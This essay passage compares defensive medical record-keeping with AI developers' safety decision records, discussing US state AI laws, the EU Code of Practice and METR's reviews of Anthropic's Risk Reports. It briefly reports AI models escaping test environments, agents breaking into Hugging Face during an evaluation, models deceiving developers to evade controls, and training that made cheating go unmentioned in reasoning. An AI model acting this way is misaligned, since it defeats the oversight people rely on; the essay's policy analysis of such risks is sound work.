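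The evidence partly supports keeping records for accountability separate from records for learning. Accountability requires the record to reach people who might penalise its author, but learning depends on the author volunteering things that nobody could otherwise discover. Clinicians consistently say they hold back when they are worried about a reader, though none of this evidence shows that protected records contain more of the real reasons.

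If a hospital keeps two records, however, doctors may put their reasoning in the protected one. A doctor who knows she can explain herself later in private has less reason to write "clot less likely, but not excluded" in a chart that a lawyer and the patient can read. The Act prevents a hospital from hiding a chart, but it can't make a doctor record her doubts there.

There is some evidence of such migration when staff fear that patients will read the record. Kristiansen, Johansen and Zanaboni (2019), in *Healthcare personnels’ experience with patients’ online access to electronic health records*, surveyed hospital staff in Northern Norway about the past year. Among those in psychiatric care, 29% had left relevant information out of the record (the paper's conclusion gives 25%), and over 8% had written it outside the official system. In other kinds of care, 18% had left something out. The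 survey was voluntary and can't show how much anyone omitted before patients had access. None of these studies compares charts from before and after a hospital joined a patient safety organisation, so the same effect is only plausible for protected case review.

If doctors saved their doubts for a protected case conference instead of writing them in the chart, even their colleagues at the conference would find it harder to learn from the case. The conference meets after the patient has been harmed, when hindsight may already have changed the doctor's memory. If she didn't record her doubts at the time, her colleagues have nothing to check that memory against.

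American privacy law contains a small example of how to limit the damage. The privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) treats psychotherapy notes separately. These are a mental health professional's notes documenting or analysing the conversation in a counselling session, and they qualify only if the therapist keeps them apart from the rest of the record. Patients have no right under the rule to see them, and therapists need the patient's authorisation for most disclosures. The 2021 access rule also excludes them.

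But the definition excludes prescriptions, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress. A therapist can't keep those from the patient by writing them in the private notes, and the next clinician can still find out what the therapist concluded and what treatment the patient received. The list doesn't include the reasons for the diagnosis, so a therapist could keep all of those in the private notes and still follow the rule.

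## What AI developers must write down, and who can use it against them

The first state laws on AI safety records require developers to publish what they tested and what they found, but mostly let them withhold their reasons for thinking the results were good enough. The privacy rule for therapists' private notes leaves a similar gap.

### Three state laws

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first law to require outside safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois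 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

Long passages match almost word for word in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since the big developers will operate in all three states.

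The laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control.

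A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a transparency report with each new model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. The company also sends the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

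| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the developer must keep | Anything it redacted from a published document, for 5 years | The same | The same, plus the full audit report while a model is deployed and for 5 more years |
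| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft's summary of the act as signed. The act sets no later start date for transparency reports, so they presumably begin in 2027.

The five-year duty to keep records is narrow. A developer must keep the passages it blacked out, but none of the three laws requires it to keep the minutes, drafts or messages in which staff argued about a release. Other laws may require it to keep these, for example once a lawsuit is likely.

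All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A company relying on this exemption will want evidence of what its staff believed when they made the statement. That is a reason to keep an honest internal record, although the same record might show that somebody had warned them.

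The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine is no more than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is legally safer for the company than a precise one.

### Results and reasons

The state laws require reasons in a few places. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It must justify redactions as far as it can without revealing what it redacted, and an incident report must include the reasons the incident qualifies as critical. But no provision requires a developer to explain why it judged a particular model safe enough to release.

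The framework comes closest, because it must describe the company's procedure for reviewing its test results and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. But a company could truthfully write that a committee reviews the evidence and the leadership decides, without telling readers how the committee interpreted any particular result.

Illinois law adds a duty to explain deviations, but places it on the auditor. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's main section. If the auditor finds a material deviation, the audit report must explain the deviation and "its rationale". If a company followed its framework but made a poor judgment within it, the auditor would have no deviation to explain.

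The auditor is entitled to see unredacted documents and whatever else the audit reasonably requires. However, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and even note-taking. The Illinois law also requires developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. That will make it easier to compare test scores across companies, but hospital regulators' coded fields had the same appeal and left little room for a clinician's doubts.

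This emphasis on results has a reasonable defence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Test results serve that purpose well. On this view, companies are trusted to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. Several contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives developers' incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested.

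California's law also requires large developers to let employees who work on the risk of critical incidents report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses every quarter, except reports that accuse them. This could leave a dated record of an objection and the company's answer. But the channel is for employees who believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. A biologist who merely thinks colleagues are reading too much into one test would probably not use it. The Illinois bill has a similar channel, and New York's law has none.

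New York could still ask for more without a new statute, because its law lets the office in charge consider additional reporting requirements.

### The European Model Report

The European Union asks developers directly for their reasoning. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks those models pose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to comply. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way.

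Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report around the time it puts a model on the market. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders had any input. OpenAI's commitment to document its justification for accepting a model's risks closely follows the Code's wording.

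The table applies these duties to the invented case of the model that scored 71% on a biology test and then made two errors when biologists questioned it.

| What happened | State transparency report | European Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 71% | Yes, in summary | Yes |
| Outside biologists tested it for a week | Yes, in summary | Yes |
| The company added filters | Yes, in summary | Yes |
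| Why the leadership thought the filters were enough | No | Yes |
| Some staff expected a clever user to fix the two errors within a month | No | Probably, as a condition that would undermine the justification |
| Who objected, and what answer they got | No | Not explicitly |

The last row matters to anyone checking how the decision was made. A company could write a sound justification after the meeting and describe the decision as "recommended by the advisory group and approved by the leadership". The AI Office would then see good reasons for the release, but couldn't tell whether those reasons had persuaded anybody.

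Developers must keep the documentation behind these reports for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. The public may get only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. From August 2026, the Act as adopted allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. Europe asks developers for the fullest explanation and can also impose the largest penalty on them. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

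### California's verifiers and auditors

Newsom signed two more bills on September 9, 2026. Both are about the people who check AI companies, but neither requires a developer to have its safety decisions checked.

SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The bill gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must propose their own metrics and methods. Verifiers can charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must have a procedure for suspending or dropping a verifier, and poor documentation is one of the failures it has to consider.

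The law states explicitly that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. A developer might hire one anyway because of a clause about lawsuits. If somebody claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it, so a company facing a lawsuit would like to have one. Doctors had a comparable reason to fill their notes with normal findings that might look good later, although an independent audit should be harder to pass than a template is to fill in.

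AB 1405 covers auditors who check whether AI companies comply with state law. By January 1, 2029, the same agency must set up a public registry of these auditors, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and may not have financial or other ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Each audit report must include a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law's rules. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry.

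The first compulsory audits under Illinois law will probably begin a year before California's registry has to exist. Illinois has its own rules on auditors' competence and independence, but the auditors will have few precedents for deciding what a good safety record looks like.

### The November 2026 proposals

On November 18, 2026, California's government published recommendations that would change this system considerably. They are proposals, and none of them is law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

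- The state would set baseline safety standards, which companies now largely set for themselves.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

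Newsom leaves office in January. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The proposal on incidents addresses a gap in SB 53. The governor's office points to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Many of these probably don't count as critical safety incidents under the law. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

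State standards would make companies easier to compare, because an auditor could measure them all against the same rule. They could also lead developers to write down whatever the standards count, as doctors did for payers under the old American billing rules. The effect would depend largely on whether the standards required a list of completed tests or an account of how the company interpreted them. The governor's announcement doesn't mention a duty to record the reasons for a release.

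### Who signs the companies' own documents

With most major models, developers already publish a system card that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. All three state laws let a company put the required disclosures in its system card instead of writing a separate transparency report. None of them requires a company to publish anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports, which also give the reasons for going ahead.

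Each decision involves several people. OpenAI's leadership decides after receiving advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, the final decision on whether a model had crossed a threshold belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the framework.

A doctor signs each note, so later readers know whom to ask about it. None of the state laws requires an executive to sign a transparency report. Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature, and AB 1405 requires a signed statement in the audit report, so readers will often know who checked the paperwork but not who accepted the risk.

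### Confidential reports and lawsuits

The three state laws exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from public-records requests, which keeps journalists and competitors from obtaining the state's copies. This protection is much weaker than the privilege for hospitals' case reviews, because the laws do not stop a court from ordering a developer to hand over its own documents.

Some of the confidential reports also go to the attorney general, who in all three states is the only one who can seek the main penalties. Illinois requires developers to send incident reports directly to the attorney general, and the New York office that receives them must consider passing them on. The laws give the public no new right to sue, although California lets employees who work on these risks sue a company that breaks the state's whistleblower rules. But all three laws leave other legal duties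 in place, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary claim and try to use a company's safety documents as evidence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, began investigating AI developers without a new AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how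 it designs its models.

Investigators enforcing rules against deception can compare the claims in a developer's published safety documents with its internal claims. Testimony may also reveal reasons that nobody wrote down. But executives who testify months later have lawyers and know how things turned out, so their accounts need to be checked against evidence from the time.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

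A claim like this makes written doubts useful to both sides. Suppose an engineer had written before the test, "The agents might get out through the package server, but I think the monitor would catch them." The state could use the first half to show the company foresaw the danger, and the company could use the second half to show it had considered the danger and taken a precaution. An engineer who knew about the lawsuit might raise the doubt aloud instead of writing it down. These are allegations and investigations, and no court has yet ruled on how much weight such a message would carry.

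### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have recently given outside evaluators more information than they give the public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

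In November, OpenAI described its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, because those examiners work for a government that can compel a bank to cooperate, while these evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it. Even so, an evaluator who follows a discussion before the company decides may be able to compare the official reasons with the ones people gave at the time, which an auditor who sees only the finished documents cannot do.

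In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on Anthropic's internal data. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and all three state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety. But because of the redactions, outside readers can see METR's conclusion and only part of the evidence for it.

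## The argument from medicine to AI, premise by premise

Researchers have filmed clinic visits and compared them with doctors' notes. Filming an AI company's release meetings is much harder, so for now the argument about AI safety records rests mostly on analogy with medicine. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. When somebody can punish authors for what they put in a record, the authors write to protect themselves.
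2. Templates and reused text let them fulfil a duty to keep records without giving their reasons.
3. A later reader learns less about the authors' judgment from records written this way.
4. AI developers write their safety decision records under the same conditions.

Conclusion: unless somebody designs them differently, AI safety decision records will be less faithful than they look.

The last three words matter because the worry is about records that seem to explain a decision but don't. A bare table of test scores isn't faithful, but nobody would mistake it for an account of a decision. The worry has some support from medicine, where reviewers with transcripts of clinic visits rated the notes as fairly accurate even though they couldn't verify everything in them.

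### Do authors protect themselves?

Clinicians in several countries say that fear of lawsuits and complaints makes them write more, and a few sonographers say it makes them write more vaguely. But one profession is weak evidence for a general claim. Cybersecurity is a second case, and in some ways it is closer to AI safety, because technical experts are reporting on a company's failings.

A company that has been hacked usually hires outside investigators to find out how it happened. If a lawyer hires the investigators, the company can try to keep their findings out of court under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about how this works in practice. Many of the lawyers had lost confidence in the protection after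 court rulings in 2020, including one about a breach at the bank Capital One.

Some responded by having less written down. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to produce a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, and explained that such a report would have to list every mistake the company had made.

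When lawyers did want a report, they helped write it. One lawyer gave investigators the guideline "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to call a particular server vulnerable. A report that leaves out judgments like "vulnerable" resembles a clinical note that has test results but no assessment.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also took notes instead of recording the interviews, because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or unwilling to take part. The investigators who complained presumably favor written reports, since companies pay them to produce them. Still, the lawyers were describing their own habits and had little reason to make them sound worse than they were.

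The law also rewards people for stating their reasons, which seems to count against the premise. Malpractice insurers tell doctors that a wrong decision is easier to defend if the note explains it, and the state AI laws excuse statements developers made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Some of the cybersecurity lawyers understood this and might ask for a full report if the client had demanding regulators or if the hackers had got in despite strong security.

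However, several lawyers preferred to have nothing in writing if the security was terrible or a lawsuit was likely. The finished reports, taken together, would therefore make corporate security look better than it was, even if every report was accurate. Because the law rewards reasons that look good, authors may protect themselves either by explaining or by keeping quiet, depending on how the explanation would look to an opponent.

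Timing is a bigger problem for the comparison, because these lawyers were working after a break-in, while a developer writes most of its safety decision records before anything has gone wrong. The evidence on documents written before an attack is mixed. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) quotes the same researchers as finding that people in the industry generally thought the benefits of reducing risk far outweighed the danger of someone using the documents against the company. But the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that some lawyers said they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, such as those with red labels.

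The law firm Shumaker defends these practices, writing that the goal is to allow candid analysis, which opponents could otherwise take out of context, and not to hide bad facts. This resembles the case for protected review in hospitals, and it may be right. But the protection depends on keeping the analysis away from outsiders. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) warns that a company can endanger it by sharing a privileged document with an outsider such as an insurer. An AI company that had its lawyers commission a safety analysis would have a similar reason not to show it to an independent evaluator.

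AI training offers a parallel, though not evidence about how staff behave. Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while the share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Can templates stand in for reasons?

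Clinicians at a New York hospital mostly answered "N/A" to a required question about patients' jobs. A developer can likewise satisfy the state laws with a system card that doesn't explain why the developer thought its safeguards were enough.

AI developers' reports also follow templates. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the sections on weapons, hacking and manipulation share most of their headings. Each has an overview, threat models, an assessment against Google's danger thresholds, outside testing and conclusions. The shared headings make the report easier to navigate and to compare with the next one. But a section that gave only test results under these headings would look as finished as one that also explained how staff had interpreted the results.

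A template can require reasons, though. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as eight numbered claims. Several have a stated strength. Strong hidden capabilities are "unlikely", for instance, but catastrophic harm from one kind of misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The section also lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

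An outsider can challenge those claims one at a time. In that respect the format is less like a billing template and more like Lawrence Weed's problem-oriented record, in which doctors had to attach every finding to a named problem. So the premise is true only in the weak sense that a template can let authors leave out their reasons.

Even the better format has limits. A team can write eight good claims after its leaders have already decided. Next time, the team will start from the same eight, and updating the evidence for each will be easier than asking whether it needs a ninth.

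Reusing an assessment isn't always a fault. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of two models would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic at least tried to say when its assessment would stop applying, which a doctor who pastes Monday's assessment into Friday's note rarely does.

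### Do readers learn less?

Residents in one intensive care unit typed less of their own notes over time, but in Oregon's outpatient clinics the amount of new text grew along with the repeated text. A reader who read the Oregon notes in full could have learned more from the later ones than from the earlier ones.

The usual objection to repeated text, that it makes new text harder to find, is weaker now that readers have AI models to help them. In one test, a model extracted facts from medical records about as well with the repeated text as without it. An auditor with similar software may still be able to find the facts they need in a long safety report.

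However, if three people objected to a release and the record mentions none of them, better search software won't recover their objections. Software also can't determine whether "risk cannot be excluded" expresses a real worry or a lawyer's caution. The premise is therefore stronger for omissions and hedging than for length, which is what most medical researchers measured.

### How similar are the two situations?

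This table compares a typical American clinician with a large AI developer.

| Condition | Clinician | AI developer | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Lawsuits, complaints, audits | Lawsuits, fines, investigations | Supports it |
| Ready-made text | Templates, copied notes, AI drafts | Standard headings, earlier reports, AI drafts | Supports it |
| Number of decisions | Many a day | A handful of major ones a year | Weakens it |
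| Payment | Long tied to documented items | Not tied to them | Weakens it |
| Expert outside readers | Rare for an ordinary note | Present at some companies | Weakens it |
| Authors | Usually one or a few | Many | Strengthens it |
| Lawyers | Mostly give general advice | May work on the draft | Strengthens it |
| Next user | A colleague, perhaps tomorrow | Often nobody who needs the reasoning at once | Strengthens it |
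| Outcome | Often known fairly soon | Rarely clear | Strengthens it |

Doctors leave things out partly because they are rushed, but AI developers have more time. The August Risk Report covers February to July and runs to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A company that can write this much could find room for a paragraph on who disagreed, so haste would be a poor explanation for leaving it out. But a company can also use the time to make its wording safer, as the cybersecurity lawyers did.

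The difference in payment weakens the argument more. American billing rules are the best explanation for the long lists of normal findings in doctors' notes, and nobody pays an AI developer by the number of tests in its report. Without that incentive, medicine gives much less reason to expect padding in safety records, though a regulator could recreate the incentive by scoring companies on completed tests. Only the evidence about liability carries over, and it is weaker.

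### What expert readers can do

Doctors' notes rarely get the kind of scrutiny that outside experts have given some AI safety reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR has also reviewed individual documents, and its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report shows how much an outside expert can achieve.

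Anthropic argued in that report that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how much that sentence left out. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would both have chosen that answer.

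Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had only summaries of these exchanges. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but worried that employees might feel pushed towards reassuring answers in a conversation. It also turned out that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

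METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was not enough to show it. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. It also expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey.

So expert readers can find what a reassuring sentence leaves out, which is a serious objection to the analogy, but METR needed more than the Risk Report to do it. Anthropic had published the five initial answers in the model's system card, and METR learned about the unanswered question through correspondence. METR also had an unpublished supplement and a shared chat channel with Anthropic's staff. A reader with only the Risk Report could not have discovered that one answer was missing.

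The weakness of this evidence doesn't prove that the record was unfaithful. If Anthropic's leaders relied on the opinions of 16 employees, a report built on that survey disclosed the basis for their decision, even though it miscounted one answer. METR assessed whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and its review doesn't settle what actually persuaded the company.

In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (the software that screens for dangerous requests) that it had failed to notice earlier. A purely defensive author would have left this out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains about the reasoning, saying that the company several times concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. That could mean the conclusion never depended on the written argument, or that Anthropic considered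 the objections and thought them too small to matter.

Outside reviewers of that report had some freedom to criticise it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. But they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, so they were better placed to test its argument than to find what it omitted.

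Experts and the public may also read different records. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version expressed more uncertainty, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR had access to the private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

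This looks like the loss of recorded doubt that the argument predicts, but the cause may be different. Anthropic gave competition, not lawsuits, as its reason for the redactions in METR's assessment of research speed. Worry about competitors can leave the same gap in a public record as worry about liability, so the gap alone isn't enough to show that anyone was writing defensively. Worry about competitors also leaves the private record intact, while fear of a court order might not.

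### Four ways the AI case is worse

A doctor who writes an assessment at least knows what she was thinking, but a company's decision may have no single set of reasons. Suppose three leaders approve the release of the invented model that scored 71% on a biology test. One trusts the filters, another thinks the model's two errors would stop a beginner, and the third expects a rival to release something similar next week. All three then approve a record that justifies the release by the filters, though that was the real reason for only one of them.

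Such differences are likely even among careful people. METR says that much of the redacted evidence on research speed had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A record that gives only the agreed interpretation would omit the other interpretations and the uncertainty. The leaders in the invented case could fix most of this problem by each writing two sentences before the meeting.

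Lawyers could make the record even less revealing. Doctors normally write their notes without a malpractice lawyer present, but a company can easily send a draft safety report to its legal department. The evidence of what lawyers do with such drafts comes from cybersecurity, where they were preparing for lawsuits. AI companies may instead use lawyers mainly to catch false statements, which would make the record more accurate, though not necessarily more revealing.

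Doctors also have a practical check on obscure notes. A colleague who takes over the next day has to decide whether to order a scan, and may phone the author if the note makes no sense. The engineers who install an AI model's filters need to know what to build, but they can build it without knowing why the leadership thought the filters were enough. The people who most need those reasons may be the ones writing the next report several months later, when some of the participants have forgotten the discussion or left the company.

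Outcomes are also a weaker check on AI developers than on doctors. If the doctor dismissed the possibility of a clot and the woman has one, somebody will probably find out. If a developer underestimates the risk of a catastrophe, there will usually be no catastrophe to reveal the mistake. Suppose each release from one company carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and each release from another carries a 1 in 100 chance. After ten releases, the safer company has a 99.9% chance of having had no catastrophes and the more dangerous one has about a 90% chance, so a record without catastrophes would hardly help a regulator tell them apart.

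Smaller claims are easier to check. METR used months of experience with Opus 4.6 to test the claim that the model couldn't automate research, and Anthropic's classifier gap eventually came to light. When a record breaks a decision into claims like these, later readers can compare them with what happened, which they can't do if the record states only that the overall risk is low.

### Is a defensive record better than none?

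Someone could accept the whole argument and still think AI developers should write these records. The conclusion is that the records will be less faithful than they look, but they could still be very useful.

Readers can find a missing survey answer only if the company writes a report, and the alternative to a long report has sometimes been very little. In 2025, Fortune reported that OpenAI would not release a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. AI safety experts also criticised the documents that Google and Meta had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 as too thin.

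Virtually everyone Schwarcz and colleagues spoke to, including most of those who discouraged reports in cybersecurity, saw a trade-off. Without a report, a company would find it harder to reconstruct the incident later, to help a regulator with an inquiry, or to judge whether its security measures worked over time.

A defensive record can be worse than no record if readers trust it too much. The false reasons that intensive-care clinicians gave for overriding drug warnings could lead an auditor to investigate the wrong problem, whereas the auditor would at least have asked about a blank. Similarly, a regulator who receives 186 confidently written pages may not ask for the meeting notes. But readers who treat a record as a list of claims to test, as METR did with Anthropic's February report, are far better off with a flawed record than with none.

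Lawmakers face a slightly different choice, since they can decide which documents a company must produce. The cybersecurity lawyers could often avoid a report because no rule required one. Where privacy law required a company to document its findings, one lawyer said the firm wrote a separate report for that purpose rather than using the privileged one. A documentation requirement therefore won't necessarily produce a candid report.

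Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the material that investigators produce after an attack, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. AI lawmakers could copy this, but they would have to decide whether a company's reasons for releasing a model should be public or protected. If only the test results were public and the argument over what they meant was protected, staff might write more honestly, but outside readers would still not know the company's reasons.

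## What the argument predicts for AI safety records, and how to test it

An analogy with medicine can suggest what to look for in AI developers' records, but it can't show what the developers do. If liability and ready-made text affect those records as they seem to affect doctors' notes, the five predictions in the table should hold. The table also lists a result that would count against each prediction.

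| Prediction | Measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents lengthen faster than their stated reasons | Share of words that explain a judgment about risk, in successive reports from one company | The share holds steady or rises |
| 2. Successive reports reuse text | Share of words that match the previous report and carry no mark saying so | Explanations share few unmarked words with earlier ones |
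| 3. Standard reassurances multiply | Stock phrases such as "risk remains low" per 10,000 words | They become rarer, or their wording changes with the test results |
| 4. Doubt and dissent appear in internal messages but not in the formal record | Share of the serious objections in messages before a decision that the record mentions | The record mentions most of them and gives the answers |
| 5. People with inside access find gaps that readers of the document could not | Gaps that a team with inside access finds and an equally expert team with only the document misses | Few such gaps, or as many that make the model look too dangerous as too safe |

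Anyone with the published reports can test the first three predictions. Testing the other two requires access to a company's messages and staff, which embedded evaluators may have and investigators can demand. Lawsuits may eventually make more messages public, but mostly about decisions that went badly, so relying on them would probably lead us to overestimate how often companies ignore dissent.

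The first prediction could come true without doing readers much harm. Suppose a report has 12 pages of explanation out of 60, and its successor has 18 out of 180. The share has halved, from 20% to 10%, but someone who reads the whole successor learns more. A tester should therefore report both the share and the number of pages of explanation. The people who mark the explanatory passages also shouldn't know which report came first, or they may find the trend they expect.

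The fifth prediction is the easiest to confirm wrongly, because no document contains everything its authors know, and insiders will find gaps even in an honest one. If the authors are protecting themselves, though, most of the gaps should make the model look safer than it is. Carelessness alone should also produce mistakes that make the model look less safe.

Newer models can also do more, which gives companies an innocent reason to write longer reports. A study could allow for this by comparing developers above the revenue threshold in the state AI laws with smaller ones, before and after the laws took effect. Researchers made a similar comparison between hospitals that could and couldn't claim the subsidy for electronic records, but they had thousands of hospitals. A study of AI developers may have only a dozen companies, and the small ones differ from the large ones in many other ways.

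### Measuring reused text

These two invented reports describe successive models from the same company. In the autumn report, italics mark every run of five or more words that also appears in the spring report.

| | Spring report | Autumn report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The model explains most steps well but makes two errors that would stop a beginner. | The model explains every step well and makes no *errors that would stop a beginner.* |
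| Judgment | We judge the risk to be low because our filters block dangerous requests. | *We judge the risk to be low because our filters block dangerous requests.* |

In the autumn report, 19 of the 28 words (68%) are reused: 6 of 15 in the evidence row (40%) and all 13 in the judgment row. The company's assessment is worded exactly as before, even though the new model no longer makes the mistakes that might have stopped a beginner.

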